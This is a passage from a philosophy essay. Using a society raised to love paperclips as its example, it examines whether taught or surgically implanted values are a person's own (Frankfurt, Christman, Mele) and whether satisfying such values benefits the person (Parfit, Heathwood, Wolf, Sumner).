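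Some philosophers wouldn't call the brother's concern a value. David Lewis wouldn't, because the brother doesn't want to have this desire. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, uses "value" only for what a person both wants and believes to be good. Still, the brother cares about paperclips and feels that the caring isn't his. The woman feels no such conflict, so we need to ask whether the lack of conflict is enough to make the concern hers.

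### Endorsing a desire

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) bases its account of free will on desires about desires, such as an addict's wish that his craving didn't move him to act. Frankfurt called a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on a "wanton". According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he counted young children as wantons. Other philosophers later turned his account into a theory of autonomy, on which a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection.

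By this test, the woman's concern is her own, but the brother's isn't. A four-year-old who cries over a bent paperclip doesn't own her concern yet, but she may later.

Frankfurt didn't think the origin of a desire affects whether it is the person's own. Mele quotes him as writing that if a person is wholeheartedly behind his desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt required only that the desire also fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind. If a woman wakes from surgery with a sudden concern for paperclips and finds it bizarre, the concern isn't yet hers. But if the surgeon also made her approve of it and connected it to her other interests, Frankfurt would have to say that she owns it as fully as the woman in the warehouse owns hers.

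What endorsing a desire involves is unclear. If it means only acknowledging the desire, the brother does this when he says, "I'm afraid that's still me." If it means approving of the desire, people don't own their bad tempers, though we normally hold them responsible for those. Holton (2009), in *Identification*, interprets Frankfurt's later view as requiring acceptance but not approval.

A worse problem is that the endorsement may not be the person's own either. The stories taught the woman both to love paperclips and to admire people who love them. If she needs a further desire to make the admiration hers, she will need another to make that desire hers, and so on without end. Frankfurt tried to stop this regress by appealing to a person's decisive commitments, and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance", in the words of the Stanford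 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. This stops the regress, but a skilled surgeon or a sufficiently strict childhood could remove any restlessness, so its absence doesn't show that her motives are her own.

### Learning how the desire arose

John Christman thought that a theory of ownership should take account of a person's history. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, pointed out that nobody is self-made, so a theory can't require people to have produced their values from nothing. He suggested asking whether the person went along with the process that produced the desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, which are roughly these:

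- The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains why she didn't resist.
- Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

The implanted case clearly fails this test, because the patient would have tried to stop the surgeon if she had known the plan beforehand. The taught case is harder to judge. At six, the woman didn't resist the stories and probably asked for more, but a six-year-old can't reflect on how a story is shaping her character. We could ask the adult instead, but the stories have already influenced her answer.

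Christman later changed the test to whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after sustained critical reflection on how it arose, as *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) explains. Brandt also wanted people to picture the origins of their attitudes, but he was interested in whether the desire would fade. The brother disowns his desire even though it hasn't faded, so Christman's test detects an alienation that Brandt's misses.

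The woman in the warehouse would probably pass. When the foreigner tells her that she learned to love paperclips from her elders, she may ask how else anyone learns to love anything. The patient might be horrified to hear about the surgery and furious with the surgeon, yet still feel that the concern for paperclips is hers, just as people who resent a cruel music teacher sometimes love the violin all their lives.

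Weimer objects that the patient's reaction depends on her present psychology, which the surgeon can arrange in advance. If he makes her indifferent to how she came by her values, she will pass the test whatever else he did, while a patient whose attitude he left alone might fail. It seems odd that changing her more thoroughly should give her a better claim to own the resulting values.

### Ann and Beth

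In Mele's best-known example, Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but enjoys other things more and works only as much as she must. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so industrious. They conclude that it is her unusual ranking of values. Neuroscientists then secretly give Beth the same ranking and wipe out every value that competes with it. *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* retells the story and stresses that both women fully support their ways of life when they reflect critically on them.

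Ann and Beth now have the same values and endorse them in the same way, so Frankfurt's test can't distinguish between them. Most people think that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and that Beth's isn't. If they are right, the explanation must lie in the women's pasts. Frankfurt would deny that the two differ in whether their values are their own. This is less outrageous than it sounds, because we can condemn what the dean did to the old Beth without denying that the new Beth's values are hers. But it is hard to believe that Beth, on the morning after the operation, is governing herself in the same way as Ann.

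Mele's explanation is that a person doesn't authentically hold a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and as a result is practically unable to get rid of it. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he added two exceptions. The value may still be hers if she arranged the bypassing herself, or if other attitudes of hers, present or past, support it. Attitudes don't count as support if they also come from bypassing that she didn't arrange and can't undo, so Beth's new enthusiasm for her new values can't make them hers.

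| Test | The taught case | The implanted case |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: she endorses the desire on reflection | Hers, if she does | Hers, if she does |
| Christman's later test: she wouldn't feel alienated from it on learning how it arose | Probably hers, if she can reflect freely | Hers only if learning about the surgery doesn't alienate her from it |
| Mele: it didn't bypass her control and leave her stuck with it | Hers, if she can question it and let it go | Not hers, if she is stuck with it and nothing untampered-with supports it |

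### What upbringing has that surgery lacks

Differences in speed, consent or intent don't explain why ordinary upbringing seems acceptable and overnight surgery doesn't. A surgeon who altered a patient's brain slightly every night for fifteen years would be no better than one who finished in an hour, and some people fall in love with an opera in an evening. No child consents to her upbringing. The elders also knew exactly what they wanted the children to become, just as the dean did with Beth.

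Surgery may be worse partly because it destroys the values a person already has, but that can't be the whole explanation. Mele's other examples do fit it. In one, an exceptionally kind person who has worked hard on her character wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. The paperclip child, by contrast, has no earlier view about paperclips for the stories to overrule. But we can imagine a surgeon who gives a concern for paperclips to a woman who had never thought about them, without removing any of her values. Her new concern still seems less her own than the warehouse woman's.

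The surgeon bypassed his patient's judgement when he could have told her the stories and let her make up her own mind. The elders' stories, by contrast, had to pass through the child's limited understanding. She could ask why the villain hated paperclips, get bored, or decide that she liked her rabbit better. As she grew up, she could compare the stories with other things she learned. Her reactions didn't give her full control over what she came to care about, but they made some difference. This kind of ability is enough for autonomy according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, which says that a person must be able to assess her values critically but needn't be their ultimate source.

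Some upbringings don't leave children this ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the worry that someone whose education stopped her from questioning her own attitudes would be governed by her "programmers". If the elders shame every child who asks whether paperclips matter, until no adult can seriously consider the question, they have done much the same thing as the surgeon. A surgeon who implants a mild fondness that his patient could drop after a week's thought wrongs her by operating without permission, but he damages her self-government less than those elders would.

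One difficulty is that bypassing is common. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* notes that many everyday influences may also change our attitudes without engaging our critical capacities. The smell of buns at a paperclip festival could have this effect. Mele's requirement that the person be stuck with the value excludes most such cases, but not all. A mother may be overwhelmed by love for her newborn partly because of hormones, and be unable to stop. Mele's exception for supporting attitudes seems to give the right answer, that her love is her own, because she already wanted to love her child. The exception applies less easily to a man who never wanted children but finds himself devoted to one, although few people would say that his love isn't his own.

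### A child with nothing to override

The woman can question her concern for paperclips, but she has to rely on her other values to do it. When she asks whether her nights in the warehouse are well spent, she judges them by loyalty and patience, which she learned to admire in the heroes of the same stories. Weimer similarly argues that a mind controller needn't destroy his victim's ability to reflect, because he can make the new value so central to her identity that she uses it to judge everything else and seldom judges the value itself.

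Mele has considered the manipulation of children in examples about moral responsibility, which differs from ownership but raises the same problem. Mickey is a nice little boy who is just old enough to deserve some credit for being kind to a playmate. Mike is a rascal. One night, manipulators replace Mike's values with ones like Mickey's. The next morning Mike is just as kind as Mickey, but Mele doesn't think he deserves credit for it.

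Michael McKenna disagrees. Neither boy controlled which values he started with, so McKenna thinks how each boy got them is "dumb luck" and can't affect whether he is a tiny bit responsible when he first acts on them. Mele replies that if the manipulators had instead given Mickey the rascal's values and he gleefully did something unkind, it would seem unfair to blame him. Mickey had already shaped his old values a little by learning from the results of his actions and adjusting his behaviour, even if he wasn't yet morally responsible for those values.

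Mele's reply works for a boy of six or seven, but a two-year-old has had almost no part in shaping her values. In her case, McKenna seems right that the source of a value makes little difference. If elders gave two-year-olds a love of paperclips with a harmless pill instead of a picture book, it would be hard to say what the children had lost at that moment, provided they could question the love equally well as adults.

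Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers make this proviso central. In *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008), they argue that we should ask whether instilling a value gets in the way of the child's becoming a responsible agent, not whether it overrode the wishes of an earlier self, because no such self exists. Teaching a child to love paperclips need not get in the way, but teaching her to panic at the thought of disagreeing with an elder probably does. Parents and teachers can act on this test, but a grown woman can't use it to decide how far to trust her own endorsement of her values, because an upbringing that let her become a responsible adult also supplied the standards she judges them by.

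Some philosophers would conclude that nobody's values are really their own. Incompatibilists about autonomy think that we can't govern ourselves if causes outside our control determine our motives. On their view, brain surgery is just an obvious example of something that is true of everyone. The foreigner can't use this view against the woman in particular, because if it implies that her love of paperclips isn't her own, neither is his contempt for them.

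A more useful response is to ask how much of what she uses to judge the value came from sources other than the one that instilled it. Suppose she also learned to love her children by living with them, learned carpentry from a neighbour who thought paperclips were silly, and spent two years abroad. If she still endorses her concern for paperclips after considering it in light of these experiences, her endorsement counts strongly toward the concern being her own. If she has only ever heard one set of stories, her endorsement is closer to repeating what they taught her. Ownership would then be a matter of degree, and it could differ between two citizens who feel equally strongly about paperclips.

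### Sour grapes

People can also come to want something because they can't have anything else. The social theorist Jon Elster called such a want an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A process the fox isn't aware of brings his wants into line with his options and spares him frustration. Elster contrasted this with deliberate character planning, as when someone sets out to stop craving what she can't afford.

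If the woman's love of paperclips came from the stories, it isn't adaptive in this sense, because the stories could have taught her to want something scarce. But suppose that women in her society are banned from going to sea and can only work in the warehouse, and she says she has never wanted to be a sailor. If the ban is lifted and she soon applies to join a ship, her earlier lack of interest was probably adaptive.

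Applying for a berth wouldn't show that her love of paperclips was false, since she might want both. She might also stay in the warehouse because she is afraid of the water after thirty years ashore, so staying wouldn't show that her preference had always been free. Elster's idea also needs limits, since everyone adjusts to what is possible. A man who stops wanting to play professional football at forty is adapting to his situation, and it would be strange to say that his new interest in gardening isn't his own.

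Serene Khader thinks that outsiders are too quick to dismiss the preferences of people with few options. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that such people often understand their situation well and make careful trade-offs. A woman may go along with a custom that harms her health because she couldn't marry if she refused, and couldn't earn a living unmarried. An aid worker who concludes that she doesn't care about her health is mistaken, because she does care about it but puts avoiding starvation first. People may also submit in one part of their lives and fight hard in another.

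Khader finds certain adaptive preferences troubling because they conflict with a person's basic flourishing and she would probably give them up in better conditions. In Khader's view, they needn't show that the person lacks autonomy. This seems a better account than one that treats deprived people as if someone else had taken over their minds. It also suggests a different remedy: if the warehouse woman prefers to stay ashore only because sailors' wives have to beg when their husbands drown, we should address the begging before we try to correct her values.

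Khader's argument doesn't remove every doubt about whether instilled values are a person's own. Some people do come to believe that they deserve less than others, and they would say so even if they had nothing to gain or lose by it. Other philosophers go further and hold that nobody who lives under another person's command can be autonomous, even if she chose that life freely. A nun who has thought hard about her vow of obedience is a difficult case for that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the view would reserve the word "autonomous" for ways of life that a particular theorist finds acceptable.

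### Choosing a value before understanding it

The philosopher L. A. Paul identified a problem with choosing new values as an adult, although we might expect chosen values to be the ones a person most clearly owns. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she calls an experience epistemically transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have had it, such as tasting durian for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what you care about. Becoming a parent is usually both. Paul imagines that you can become a vampire and that all your friends who have done it recommend it. You can't imagine what it is like, and their enthusiasm is hard to interpret because they now have vampires' tastes.

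The foreigner who is thinking of marrying into the paperclip society is in a similar position. Everyone there tells her that caring about paperclips makes life richer, but they were brought up to care, so she would expect them to say so. By her present values, the festivals seem like a waste of time. She could instead judge by the values she would have after joining, but she doesn't hold those yet. Paul suggests that we can choose rationally in such cases if we choose in order to discover who we would become.

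Critics reply that we can learn a lot from other people's experience. The foreigner could talk to people who married in and later left, for instance. She might learn from them how likely she is to be happy, but not which set of values to judge by. So if Paul is right, even a fully informed adult who signs up for the paperclip surgery is consenting to something she can't yet properly evaluate. The value could still be hers under Mele's exception, because she arranged the bypassing herself.

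Agnes Callard objects to treating such a change as a single decision. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes acquiring a value as gradual work. Her examples include a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. The student doesn't love it yet, so she can't be acting from a full appreciation of its worth, but she wants more than a good grade. Callard says she acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she grasps only dimly. When she falls asleep during a symphony, she sees this as her own failing and tries again.

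Callard uses this to answer a puzzle about how a person can make herself. A new value that follows from the values she already has isn't really new, but one that doesn't follow from them looks like something that happened to her, not something she did. Callard answers that the aspirant is guided by the value she is trying to acquire, though she understands it poorly. Her later self, who understands it better, sets the standard for what she is doing now.

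The foreigner at the festivals could fit either Schmidtz's description or Callard's. If she just wants to share something with her family, bottle tops would do equally well so long as her husband loved them. If she suspects that her husband sees something in paperclips that she is missing, and works at seeing it, she is an aspirant in Callard's sense. Her eventual love of paperclips would then be her own achievement, unlike that of the surgeon's patient. But there may be nothing in paperclips to see. Someone who treats her boredom as a personal failing can talk herself into almost anything, and to her this may feel exactly like learning to appreciate Bach.

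Children may also help to form their own values. A ten-year-old girl does this when she notices that her grandmother goes quiet on opening an old crate, and tries to feel what her grandmother feels. This is another reason not to think of upbringing as the slow alteration of a passive child.

Even a value that someone acquires on purpose can stop being hers. Weimer retells Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to study addiction from the inside. Later she decides that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to stop, but she can't get rid of the craving, even though she had full control over how it began. Conversely, a concern that the elders gave a child without asking her may become her own once she is able to give it up but, after thinking about it, keeps it.

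### Tyler John's change of mind

On Clearer Thinking, Tyler John describes replacing one set of values with another. He went to a Christian college as an evangelical who thought gay marriage was America's great moral crisis. He says that as a freshman he would have claimed to value only God intrinsically. By the time he graduated, he was a utilitarian, a vegan and an animal rights activist. He says ten years of studying ethics dragged him "kicking and screaming" to utilitarianism.

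John's later values may be no more his own than his first ones. He thinks that people defer to their parents and religious communities, and that local norms are the best guide to what anyone will do. This gives some support to the obvious view that his first values belonged to his community and the later ones were his own, but philosophy departments also have local norms, which could have shaped his later values. John also admits that, from his former self's point of view, he "never should have taken those classes", because they took him so far off course. A devout student who avoided philosophy to protect his faith might say that he was staying true to himself.

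Each set of values was probably John's own at the time by Frankfurt's test, because he seems to have been wholehearted about both. The later values have a somewhat better claim under Mele's test, because the ethics classes gave John arguments, which he could resist and for some years did. We don't know how far his earlier surroundings allowed him to question what he believed, but he was evidently able to question it in the end, so nobody had made those beliefs impossible for him to give up. He also had the advantage of having lived with both sets of values when he chose between them, though a utilitarian who converted to Christianity at thirty would have the same advantage.

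John's later history makes the obvious verdict even less secure. After his partner died in 2022, he found that he cared a great deal about preserving her agency and pursuing what she had wanted to. This made little sense to him as a utilitarian, but it seemed very important. He now thinks he was probably in bad faith when he insisted that he cared as much about an insect's happiness as a loved one's. He describes his utilitarian side and his other attachments as roommates in the same brain who have to find a way to get along.

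Greenberg thinks people should follow what they intrinsically value over what they rationally endorse, and he suspects that John's endorsement of utilitarianism is just another intrinsic value. John isn't sure he can separate the two either. His case raises a difficulty for Frankfurt's original test, under which only his utilitarian commitments would have been truly his a few years earlier. John didn't choose his concern for his partner's wishes or reason his way to it, and for a while it conflicted with the principles he endorsed. But it grew out of his love for her, and it would be very strange to say that it wasn't his own.

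## Whether satisfying a taught value does the person any good

Even if the woman's concern for paperclips is entirely her own, she may gain nothing when more paperclips exist. Whether she does is a question about her well-being. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood says the central question about well-being is which things are in themselves of ultimate benefit or harm to a person. Before telling their first story, the elders should have asked the related question of whether children who learn to care about paperclips will have better lives than they otherwise would.

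### A crate she hears about

Suppose a spacecraft leaves another crate of paperclips on the dead moon, and a neighbour tells the woman. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) distinguishes three kinds of theory about what would make her better off.

Hedonists about welfare think that a person's life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. They would say that the woman is better off because the news delights her, not because of the crate itself, and that an equally pleasing joke would have done her just as much good.

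Desire-satisfaction theorists think that what is good for people is getting what they want, though they usually count only what people want for its own sake. The woman wants the crate for its own sake, so on this view she benefits from it, and the more she wants it, the more she benefits.

Objective-list theorists think that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. Crates of paperclips are unlikely to be on anyone's list, but guarding them could still be good for the woman if it makes her skilled and gives her friends. Parfit also suggests that it might be bad for people to take aesthetic pleasure in something ugly, so if paperclips are ugly, enjoying how they look might be bad for her.

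Hedonists and desire-satisfaction theorists would say the same about a patient whose concern for paperclips came from surgery. For hedonists, she benefits as much as the woman if she is as pleased. For desire-satisfaction theorists, she does if she wants the crate as much. An objective-list theorist can treat the patient and the woman differently, because Parfit mentions being manipulated as one of the bad things. In the pleasure case, the person doesn't care about the moon, so the crate doesn't benefit him on any of these theories. A bowl of paperclips on his desk does benefit him according to hedonism and any objective list that includes enjoyment. It also benefits him on a desire-satisfaction theory, since he wants the experience of handling them.

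### A crate she never hears about

Suppose the neighbour forgets to tell the woman about the crate. A hedonist would say she is no better off, but on the simplest desire-satisfaction theory she is, because there is a crate where she wanted one.

Parfit rejects that theory because of a similar case. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. It is hard to believe that this recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. It is at least as hard to believe that a spacecraft unloading paperclips would keep improving the woman's life while she lay in bed with a cold.

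One response is to count only desires about one's own life, which Parfit calls the Success Theory. He imagines an exile who will never hear from his children again. On this theory, if an avalanche kills one of them, the exile's life hasn't gone worse. But if the children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, he has failed at something he wanted to do with his life, and that is bad for him even if he never finds out. Similarly, the crate on the moon wouldn't benefit the woman, but if the roof she repaired lets in the rain after she retires, the rusting paperclips are bad for her because she wanted to be a good guardian.

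Heathwood objects in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that the restriction excludes too much. Some people want their team to win as much as they want anything for themselves, and a win seems to do them good. He suggests requiring instead that the person be aware of getting what she wants. The woman then benefits from the crate if the neighbour tells her about it, but not otherwise. This fits most people's reaction to the stranger, but many people can't accept its implication that a husband's affair does his wife no harm if she never finds out and it never affects her in any other way.

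Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, also thinks that nothing can make our lives go better or worse unless it affects our experience. He asks when people are supposed to benefit if something they wanted happens only after they die. If they benefit afterwards, nobody is left to receive the benefit, and if they benefit while they are alive, a later event seems to change the past. But he doesn't think experience is all that matters, because people who discover that someone has deceived them about their achievements, or about other people's feelings for them, are often hurt and angry. They wanted their achievements to be real as well as to seem real.

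It therefore also matters what we say if the neighbour is lying and there is no new crate. Setting aside the woman's other desires, the theories give these answers:

| Is she better off? | Real crate, and she hears of it | Real crate, but she never hears of it | No crate, but she believes there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simplest desire theory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Desire theory that requires awareness | Yes | No | No |
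| Objective-list theory | Only if enjoyment is on the list | No | Perhaps worse off, because the neighbour has deceived her |

### The man who counts blades of grass

John Rawls gave an earlier and more famous version of the man counting the grass in his backyard. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes a clever man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Parfit adds that the man knows he could make great progress in some useful part of applied mathematics but would rather count grass. If getting what he wants is what makes his life go well, counting grass could be better for him than making important discoveries.

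Rawls accepted that counting grass is this man's good if his nature is to enjoy nothing else and there is no feasible way to change him. That seems humane, but the elders can't make the same argument about a newborn baby, who might learn to love mathematics or music instead of paperclips.

Heathwood (2005, *The Problem of Defective Desires*) defends the desire-satisfaction theory against examples like this one. He thinks they seem convincing because we care about more than welfare, and also want ourselves and the people we love to achieve things and live with some dignity. It is a pity that the grass counter's life lacks excellence, but it doesn't follow that he is badly off. If we took him away from his lawns for his own good, we would probably harm him.

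Heathwood supports this by imagining himself in a dentist's waiting room, loving the elevator music while his twin listens to Mozart. Their desires to hear their music are equally strong, and they enjoy it equally. Mozart may be better music, but that hardly seems to make the twin better off during that hour. By the same reasoning, a night in the warehouse can be as good for the woman as a night at the opera is for somebody else.

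Heathwood also distinguishes what is good in itself for someone from what is good for her overall. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river gets something good, but the illness that follows outweighs it. Similarly, the woman gets something good from each night in the warehouse, even if the nights are bad for her overall because they keep her from her children.

Heathwood treats artificially produced desires in much the same way. If a late-night advert makes someone want a gadget, the desire is often gone by the time the gadget arrives, and then having it does them no good. But if they are still glad to have it, they have benefited, even though an advert created the desire. Heathwood says he can make sense of calling a desire "inauthentic", even one produced by brainwashing, only if this means that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires. The woman's brother, who wishes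 he didn't care about paperclips, has such a conflict.

Like Christman's test of ownership, this account favours the more thorough surgeon. An implanted concern may be bad for the patient overall if it gets in the way of her old desires, but not if the surgeon removes those desires too. Heathwood could reply, as Frankfurt could about Beth, that the surgeon wronged the person the patient was before. But many people will feel that the more thorough operation did her more harm, which is hard to explain by adding up her present desires.

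### An injection every morning

The grass counter already had the desire he satisfies. Parfit asks whether we could benefit someone by giving her a new desire and then satisfying it. In his example, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can satisfy at once because you will always have plenty of the drug. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if you didn't satisfy it within an hour. Otherwise you will live as you do now.

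Most people would turn this down. But suppose we measure how well a life goes by giving each desire a strength, adding the strengths of the desires a person satisfies, and subtracting the strengths of those she doesn't. Say that your present life scores 2,000 a year and that your new desire has a strength of 8:

8 × 365 = 2,920

2,000 + 2,920 = 4,920

The injections have more than doubled your score, although you don't enjoy them and they achieve nothing. If you also dislike being an addict, and so have an unsatisfied desire of strength 3 every day, we subtract 3 × 365 = 1,095, and your score is still 3,825. You would have to dislike your addiction as strongly as you crave the drug to cancel out the gain.

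Paperclips would work as well as the drug, and the elders could choose something even easier to provide. If they taught children to want there to be sand in the desert, with a strength of 8, the children could get their 2,920 points a year by thinking of the Sahara once a day. Parents who taught their children to care about justice would often lower the children's scores, because there is so much injustice. If this is how welfare works, the best upbringing would give a child strong desires for things that are bound to happen anyway.

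Parfit objects to avoiding this result by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain strongly wants not to be in that state, and would also prefer not to have that desire. If we ignored it, we would have to say that being in great pain isn't bad for that person.

Heathwood suggests a better reply, which is to count only desires for things that genuinely appeal to the person. The addict is disposed to get his injection but doesn't find it attractive. Like Berridge's rats at the electric rod, he has an urge without any liking. This reply excludes the addict's desire but not the woman's, since she finds paperclips very attractive. Perhaps it shouldn't exclude hers, since parents who teach a child to love birdsong do her a favour, partly because birds are easy to find. But the elders could still raise a child's score more by making her love sand than by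 making her love something difficult or rare.

### Preferring one whole life to another

Parfit's own remedy is to count only global preferences, which concern a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole, instead of adding up particular desires. You would prefer not to become an addict, and if you became one, you would prefer to be cured. These preferences already take the daily cravings into account, so satisfying the cravings adds nothing.

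He thinks this also gives the right answer when someone must choose between fifty wonderful years and an endless life barely worth living. Suppose each wonderful year scores 20,000, for a total of a million. A life that scored 10 a year would exceed that total after 100,000 years, but most people would still prefer the fifty wonderful years.

Heathwood objects that some people never form preferences about their life as a whole, and that animals can't. He also mentions that de Lazari-Radek and Singer doubt whether such preferences should always override particular ones.

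Taught values pose a more serious problem. Parfit's remedy works because the addict would prefer a life without the drug whether or not he had taken it. Suppose the drug also made him glad to be an addict and sorry for people who aren't. He would then prefer the addicted life as a whole. The stories had a similar effect on the woman, who wants paperclips and also thinks that a life spent guarding them is the best she could have had. If she had grown up abroad with her cousin, she would have thought such a life absurd.

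More information about the lives she could have led might not change this preference, just as Brandt's month of picturing the facts might not end her desire for the crate.

When a person would have been content with either alternative, Parfit compares how strongly they would have preferred each. He imagines choosing between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, then staying at home gives him the better evening. This seems sensible for an evening. But suppose the woman prefers her life with a strength of 9, and would have preferred a life abroad, if she had led one, with a strength of only 6. By this test, the elders' teaching was good for her. If her preference had a strength of only 5, the test would favour the life abroad, but the elders could have raised that strength above 6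 by holding more festivals. The teaching can therefore strengthen the preference we are supposed to use to judge whether it was good for her.

We could instead give priority to the preferences a person has before the change. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon her career, goals and loved ones but raise her lifetime well-being. It argues that the pill could be worse for her if she would rather stay true to what she cares about now. This is a good reason for an adult to refuse the paperclip surgery, even if she would be delighted with the result. But a baby has no career or goals to stay true to, so we can't judge the stories by her earlier preferences.

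So we can't use global preferences to determine whether the woman's upbringing was good for her. It may have been, but we need some other reason to think so.

### Sisyphus and his stone

In Greek myth, the gods make Sisyphus roll a huge stone up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined the gods taking pity on him and putting a substance in his veins that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thought Sisyphus would then have an excellent life.

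Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, disagrees. She can imagine only two ways someone could find stone rolling fulfilling. Either the drug makes Sisyphus see something in it that isn't there, or it dulls his mind so that he no longer notices how pointless the work is. Either way, she thinks he is worse off in at least one respect, though she leaves open whether he is worse off overall.

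Susan Wolf thinks that a good life includes meaning, which is different from both happiness and morality. In her words, meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". The person must love something worth loving and also act on that love, for example by creating or protecting the thing. A woman whose world revolves around her goldfish has the love, but the goldfish is probably not a worthy object of it. Doing something worthwhile without caring about it isn't enough either. If Sisyphus's stone happened to scare vultures away from a nearby town, but he knew and cared nothing about the town, this would not make his life more meaningful.

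By this standard, the woman in the warehouse has the love and the activity. A new crate on the moon adds no meaning to her life unless she had something to do with it. Mending the roof might add meaning, but only if paperclips are worth loving, and Wolf doesn't offer a theory of what is worth loving.

The woman might compare herself to a basketball player. Wolf thinks basketball can give a player's life meaning because the game's value doesn't depend on that player's interest in it. The same seems true of the warehouse, since the neighbours would treasure its paperclips even if the woman lost interest. The comparison is fair for the paperclips that people use in their festivals, but weaker for the crate on the moon, and weaker still if the neighbours care only because of the same stories.

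Wolf thinks people want meaning partly because they want their lives to be valuable from a point of view other than their own and don't want to be alone. The woman's neighbours admire her, so she may feel that both wishes are met. But Wolf says that thinking we aren't alone doesn't satisfy our wish not to be alone, and that our lives don't become worthwhile just because we think they are.

Heathwood could accept much of this and say that meaning is something we care about besides welfare. Wolf, however, thinks that a meaningful life is good for the person who lives it. Parfit ends his discussion by mentioning a similar possibility, that what is good for people is to have knowledge, love and beauty while also strongly wanting them, and that neither the good things nor the wanting has much value alone. If that is right, the strong desire the elders gave the woman does her little good unless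 what they taught her to love is worth loving.

### Contentment that others taught

If we ask the woman how her life is going, she says she is very happy with it. In *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, Sumner (1996) thinks well-being is closely connected with this kind of happiness, which includes satisfaction with the conditions of one's life as well as pleasant feelings. But he requires the happiness to be authentic, which means the person must be adequately informed about her life and her satisfaction with it must be autonomous.

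The requirement of information is meant for people like a woman who has relied for years on the devotion of an unfaithful partner. When she finds out, she may decide that her life was going badly all along, or she may be grateful for the comfort she had. Sumner lets her decide how much the missing facts matter. In the paperclip society, a guardian who learns that her crates have been empty for ten years will probably decide that those years went badly for her, but one who learns about the staple in the peace treaty may not mind.

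Autonomy is harder to establish. Sumner requires it because people judge their lives by standards they learned from others, and someone who grew up expecting very little may be content with very little (adaptive preference). The woman's contentment comes from the same stories as her desire, so we can't use it to show that satisfying the desire is good for her. If Parfit's improved drug makes an addict rate her life 9 out of 10 instead of 6, the higher rating is no better evidence than the extra 2,920 points.

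If the woman's happiness isn't autonomous, we lose our reason to take her word that she is well off, but she isn't necessarily badly off. To decide whether her happiness is autonomous, we would need one of the tests of ownership, and these give conflicting results for people like her.

Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions commit him to an extreme form of subjectivism. The paperclip society suggests one reason to worry about this. If each person decides which facts matter to her, the elders could teach children that it doesn't matter whether the crates are full, as long as everyone believes they are. A guardian who had learned this would count as adequately informed even if she wrongly believed that the empty crates in her warehouse were full.

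These doubts affect some kinds of happiness much more than others. In his earlier article, Sumner grants that hedonists are right about physical pleasure and pain, which people typically like or dislike just because of how they feel. Suppose thirty years of damp have given the woman arthritis. The elders may have taught her to be proud of it, and she may sincerely say it was worth it, but her hands still hurt when she turns the key, and that pain is bad for her whatever she was taught.
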